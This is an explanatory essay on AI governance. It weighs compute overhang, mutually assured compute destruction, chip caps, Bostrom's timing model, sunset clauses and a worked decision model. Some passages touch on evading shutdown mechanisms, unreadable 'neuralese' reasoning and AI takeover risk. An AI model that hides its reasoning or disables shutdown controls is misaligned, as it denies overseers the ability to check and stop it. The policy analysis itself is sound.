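In his Forethought article on the plan, Tom Davidson estimates how much faster an intelligence explosion might be if it happened after 2030. On the planners' figures, computing power grows about fivefold a year at first, reaching roughly a hundred times its 2030 level by 2033. Growth then slows, and computing power rises by about another hundredfold by 2040. The planners also estimate that each tenfold rise would make an explosion about five times as fast. After two tenfold rises, an explosion in 2033 would be 25 times as fast as one in 2030 (5 × 5). After four, an explosion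 in 2040 would be about 600 times as fast (5⁴ is 625, which Davidson rounds down). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The answer depends heavily on the fivefold estimate. The table shows how long the same one-year explosion would last with smaller values.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in computing power | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
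|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4½ days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |

A reader of the Forethought article objected that more chips can't shorten every step. For example, they can't shorten a week-long wait to see whether an attempt worked. Ord makes a similar point about the minimum length of a round of improvement. If such waits made up 30 days of the original year, the explosion would still take about 43 days in 2033 and just over 30 in 2040. The objection makes a one-day takeoff hard to believe, but a government would also struggle to respond to a takeoff that lasted a month.

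Unused techniques could also accumulate under Plan A, because companies publish algorithms that regulators may then forbid them to use. A company that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. The AI Futures Project also wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. More companies could then start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to go first if it suspected that another was about to.

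How much harm the plan does depends on what would have happened without it. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times as fast could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra chips could create the danger that the plan was meant to avoid. When Ho and Whitfill adjusted for scarce chips, their estimate of r for language models fell to 0.63, which describes a world of this kind.

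### The planners' answer

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says the planners address this problem in supplementary material and through mutually assured compute destruction, which would remove most of the extra chips if the deal failed. Each country would expose its data centres to attack. It would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep its chips running, so its rival could shut the chips down by withholding the messages.

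Whatever governments decided, they would have to act very quickly. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks and inspectors needed several days to confirm it, the violator might have copied its improved models elsewhere before anyone destroyed the data centres. It might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism. Davidson adds that a third power would make the arrangement harder to run. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country alone could destroy them all. The United States would have to trust China to do its share, but China and Europe might be cheating together.

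The planners have reasons for accepting these risks. Companies can make AI more capable by running very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check. Smaller models with cleverer software might do as well by reasoning in internal codes, called "neuralese", that nobody can read. Davidson agrees that models with readable reasoning are probably safer and considers this a big advantage of Plan A.

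### Capping chips instead of software

An alternative is to ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. If the agreement failed, an intelligence explosion would start with far fewer chips. Governments would also find it easier to pause again, because no company would own a huge stock of chips to switch to research.

A cap on chips might slow AI progress directly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled METR's time horizon and concluded that its growth must be proportional to growth in computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, a time horizon that doubled every three months would instead double every six. But their model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so it can't show how well a cap would work against one.

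A cap would also make secret projects more threatening. In Plan A, hidden chips matter less each year because legal chips multiply. Under a cap, hidden chips would remain about 1% of the world's computing power, and secret projects could use any better algorithms that leaked to them. Davidson suggests countering this with stronger security, algorithms that work only on very large numbers of chips, and software that runs badly on any hardware except the legal projects' own.

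He is not sure which approach is safer, but would start by capping chips because that decision is easier to reverse. If governments found they couldn't trust models whose reasoning they couldn't read, they could lift the cap and build more data centres, though this would take time. If they had instead started by building the chips, and then found they couldn't detect cheating fast enough, they would have to scrap data centres and factories that much of their economies had come to depend on.

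This argument treats chips as the main thing people cannot undo, but nobody can take back an algorithm once a secret project has it. Starting with a cap therefore leaves more options open only if companies can stop their best new algorithms from spreading, or make them useless to anyone with few chips.

The choice of strategy also affects who would win a race if the agreement failed. In Plan A, the American share of computing power falls from 80% to 35% by 2040 and China's rises from 8% to 20%, while published research lets China catch up on algorithms. Davidson fears that China could then win, and that its victory would probably put one dictator in charge of the world. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of that outcome. A cap on chips would preserve more of the American lead, but that would make it harder to persuade China to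 sign.

### Moving early to avoid a sudden jump

Concern about overhang once led OpenAI to argue against delay. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that many people at the company thought AGI would be safest if it arrived soon and then improved slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two people outside OpenAI, sets out the case for this view, though they did not fully accept it.

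The post argues that a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then study powerful systems directly, legislators can see what they are regulating, and the public can get used to the technology. So it may be worth giving up some time now to get more time later. Progress comes in small steps if companies use new chips and techniques as soon as they become available, but it may come in one large step if they hold back while chips accumulate. The post also argues that coordination was easier in 2023, when a handful of Western companies led the field and most of them took the risks seriously.

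A commenter replied that nobody can just choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. Companies can make AI arrive sooner, but it might still take off quickly, and they would then have lost time without getting a slower takeoff.

Two other commenters offered rough numbers showing that the disagreement depends on how valuable time during the takeoff is compared with time now. One guessed that better algorithms matter about as much as better chips. During a six-month pause on algorithms, chips would keep improving, so developers would later make up about three months of the lost progress. The pause would gain six months at today's level of AI and lose three at a more dangerous level. By that estimate, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during the takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month now. The other commenter thought a month during the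 takeoff was worth ten times as much to alignment research, in which case the pause would lose more than it gained.

Part of the case has weakened since 2023. Fist and colleagues estimated that China was only about eight months behind the United States, so Western companies could no longer set the pace among themselves. OpenAI's plans for more chips are also in tension with its argument, an objection made in the 2024 forum post *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. If a large stock of chips makes an intelligence explosion faster, as Davidson's calculation assumes, a company that wants a slow takeoff has a reason not to enlarge the stock, even if it uses every chip immediately.

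### When a pause does the most good

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a position between these two. He argues that companies should move quickly until they can build AGI, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced and well-behaved AI might prevent many of those deaths.

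His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everybody, the launch increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Few people would want to launch at such odds if waiting could improve them. Bostrom therefore adds safety research, which reduces the risk each year. In this version, the wait that gives the longest average life is

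t = ln[R(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)] / s

where R is the risk at the start, s is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a wait of about 3.2 years. By then the risk is just under 10%. Another year would take about two percentage points off it, while about 2.5% of people would die from other causes. If safety work reduced the risk by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that the best choice would be to launch at once.

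Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest soon after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can examine the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. A pause of months or a few years would often be worthwhile at that point, whereas the same pause today would achieve less. If people later decided that an early pause had been pointless, they might refuse a second one when it mattered.

He also considers what to do when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this model, its risk of causing catastrophe could be anything from 1% to 99%, and researchers test it each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with an 80% risk passes a test 20% of the time, and one with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time. The tests distinguish poorly between a 10% risk and a 20% risk, but they still make it better to fix a rule for responding to the results than to fix a launch date.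 Under such a rule, a run of passes brings the launch forward and a run of failures postpones it. Most proposals for a pause lack this kind of if-then commitment about when to resume.

These results depend on counting only the interests of people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer wait for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. In a forum note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left that analysis for later and that it would be needed to decide which timing is best overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

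### Choices that later governments cannot undo

Overhang makes it dangerous to end a restraint too abruptly, but a restraint can also last too long. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, people have organised their lives around it, and changing course has become slow and expensive. Collingridge noted that in the early days of motoring, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

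Collingridge's dilemma supports both sides of the argument about committing early. Governments may never again find it as easy to restrain automated research as they do now, but they have not yet seen what they want to restrain. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Much of Plan A would be hard to correct. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of further research published the day after the scenario, acknowledges that there is still "tons of uncertainty" about the best course.

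Publishing AI research is the hardest part of the plan to reverse, but a delay before each release would limit the damage. Companies could first show new methods only to regulators and auditors from several countries, who would release each one after six months unless they found it dangerous. The delay would reduce the benefit of publishing, because outside researchers would see new methods later and rivals would take longer to catch up. But releasing a dangerous method by mistake would expose only that method instead of all of them.

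Legislators often deal with uncertainty through a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless they renew it, or a review clause, which requires someone to reconsider it at a set time. For example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, originally required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. It also required regular reviews of those limits and allowed governments to tighten them without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996.

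Even this quick procedure normally took six months to bring a tighter limit into force, longer than some fast takeoffs would last. An annual review would also be too slow. At the rate Chan and colleagues calculated, a year of progress every five weeks, ten years of progress would pass between reviews. An AI agreement would therefore need reviews triggered by events, such as computing power doubling or a model passing a certain test.

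A sunset clause can also be dangerous if it covers the wrong provision. If Plan A's ceiling on capability expired in 2033, companies would be free to race with a hundred times as much computing power as in 2030. An emergency power to search companies, however, could safely expire on the same day. The table shows how governments might treat different parts of an agreement.

| Commitment | How hard it is to reverse | Suitable clause |
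|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers to search or close companies | Easy in law, though officials may resist | Expires unless legislators renew it |
| Ceiling on AI capability | Easy to raise, hard to lower once people rely on stronger AI | Stays until governments decide otherwise, with regular reviews |
| Cap on chips | Governments can lift it, but new factories take years | Review whenever safety evidence changes |
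| Permission to build many more chips | Governments would have to destroy valuable property | Separate approval for each expansion |
| Publication of all research | Impossible for anything already published | Delay before each release |

Officials might not use sunset clauses as intended. Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers permanent when they were about to expire. Bostrom worries that a pause on AI could also last indefinitely, without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps choosing to wait a little longer.

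The danger that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading company slows down alone, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government's moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. For people who think superintelligence would be disastrous, that permanence is an argument for the ban.

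A slow takeoff would also cause problems for a fixed plan. If AI took fifteen years to go from human level to far beyond it, a treaty signed at the start might name companies that no longer existed and limit chips that nobody used. Other countries might have reached the frontier, and voters might care most about unemployment or a war that the negotiators had not foreseen. The 2023 case for moving early relied on a Western monopoly at the frontier that disappeared within three years. Governments would at least have time to renegotiate in a slow takeoff, if the original agreement let them.

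### A worked comparison

A simple model can show when committing is worthwhile despite these risks. Its numbers are invented and only illustrate which disagreements matter.

Let an unprepared fast takeoff cause a loss of 100, and let an effective response reduce the loss to 30. A government has three choices. It can bind itself now to slow AI development, which costs 20 whether or not a fast takeoff comes. It can adopt a trigger rule, which costs 3 to prepare but works only with probability q. Or it can wait, which costs nothing but leaves it unprepared. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, the expected losses are:

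- binding now: 20 + 30p
- trigger rule: 3 + p(100 − 70q)
- waiting: 100p

The trigger rule costs little because it relies on cheap preparations like those Fist and colleagues recommend. In a fast takeoff, the government loses 30 if the rule works, which has probability q, and 100 if it fails, so its average loss is 30q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 70q.

When p is 0.5, binding now gives an expected loss of 35 and waiting gives 50. The trigger rule gives 53 − 35q, so it beats waiting if q is above about 0.09 and binding now if q is above about 0.51. The next table shows the losses for other values, with the lowest in each row in bold.

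| Chance of a fast takeoff | Binding now | Waiting | Trigger, q = 0.3 | Trigger, q = 0.6 | Trigger, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 10 | 10.9 | 8.8 | **6.7** |
| 30% | 29 | 30 | 26.7 | 20.4 | **14.1** |
| 50% | 35 | 50 | 42.5 | 32 | **21.5** |
| 80% | 44 | 80 | 66.2 | 49.4 | **32.6** |

A very reliable trigger rule is best in every row, but a government can't choose q freely. If q is only 0.3, waiting is best when a fast takeoff has a 10% chance, the trigger rule is best at 30%, and binding now is best at 50% and 80%. Two people who disagree only about the chance of a takeoff could therefore favour different policies, and each could switch among the three as the evidence changed.

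For the rule to work, someone has to notice the takeoff in time, and the people in charge then have to honour it. If each has a 70% chance, the chance of both, q, is 0.49, and at even odds of a takeoff the rule does slightly worse than binding now. If the chance of noticing is 90%, a 57% chance that the people in charge honour the rule is enough for it to do at least as well as binding now. If the chance of noticing is only 50%, the rule does worse even if they are certain to honour it.

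This gives a rough value for better monitoring. Suppose the chance of honouring the rule is 70%, and evaluators inside the companies raise the chance of noticing from 50% to 80%. Then q rises from 0.35 to 0.56, and the rule's expected loss falls from 40.75 to 33.4. The evaluators would therefore be worth up to about 7 units of loss to a government that has already settled on the trigger rule. They would be worth at most 1.6 to a government that could still bind itself now, because binding has an expected loss of only 35.

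The comparison depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is. If an unprepared takeoff costs 1,000 and an effective response cuts this to 300, while the costs of binding and preparing stay the same, the trigger rule needs a q of about 0.95 to beat binding now. That is why people who fear extinction are rarely satisfied with a rule that will probably work. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what Plan A would cost if AI progressed more slowly than the plan assumes, and guessed that a supporter would rather mishandle a world of ordinary AI than a world on its way to superintelligence.

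The best choice also depends on how much is lost by binding. At the original stakes and even odds of a takeoff, a trigger rule would have to work 94% of the time to beat binding if that loss were only 5. If the loss were 40, even waiting would be better than binding. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument about deaths from disease would put the loss high, especially for a long delay, while someone who thinks that automated research mainly benefits a few companies would put it low.

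In the model so far, binding now is certain to work, which is too generous given how many pledges have weakened. If it works with probability b, its expected loss at even odds is 70 − 35b. With b at 0.8, the loss is 42, and the trigger rule now needs to work only about 31% of the time to do better. Overhang further weakens the case for binding. If a collapsed commitment left behind enough chips to raise the loss from 100 to 150, the expected loss from binding would be 47, and a trigger rule that worked 18% of the time would do better.

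False alarms count against the trigger rule. Suppose the trigger has a 30% chance of going off when no fast takeoff is coming, and the government then takes the full loss of 20 from a slowdown it didn't need. At even odds of a takeoff, this adds 3 to the expected loss and raises the break-even value of q from 0.51 to 0.6. The government could avoid some false alarms by setting the trigger higher, but it would then notice a real takeoff later.

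The model also leaves out who bears the losses. The country in the lead might give up a great deal by slowing down, while a country with no AI companies would give up almost nothing and face the same danger. The two could accept every number in the table and still disagree about a treaty. A government also doesn't have to choose one policy for everything. It could commit now to a few measures that require little sacrifice and are easy to reverse, and set conditions that would trigger the rest.

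The model also doesn't allow a government to learn and then change its policy. Suppose research next year will show whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 90% or 10%, and both answers look equally likely today. Waiting for the answer and binding itself only if the chance is 90% gives the government an expected loss of 28.5, compared with 35 for binding now. This assumes that the government can still get the commitment a year later. Rivals might refuse to sign by then, or the takeoff might already have begun, so waiting is better only if the chance of still getting the commitment is above about 70%.
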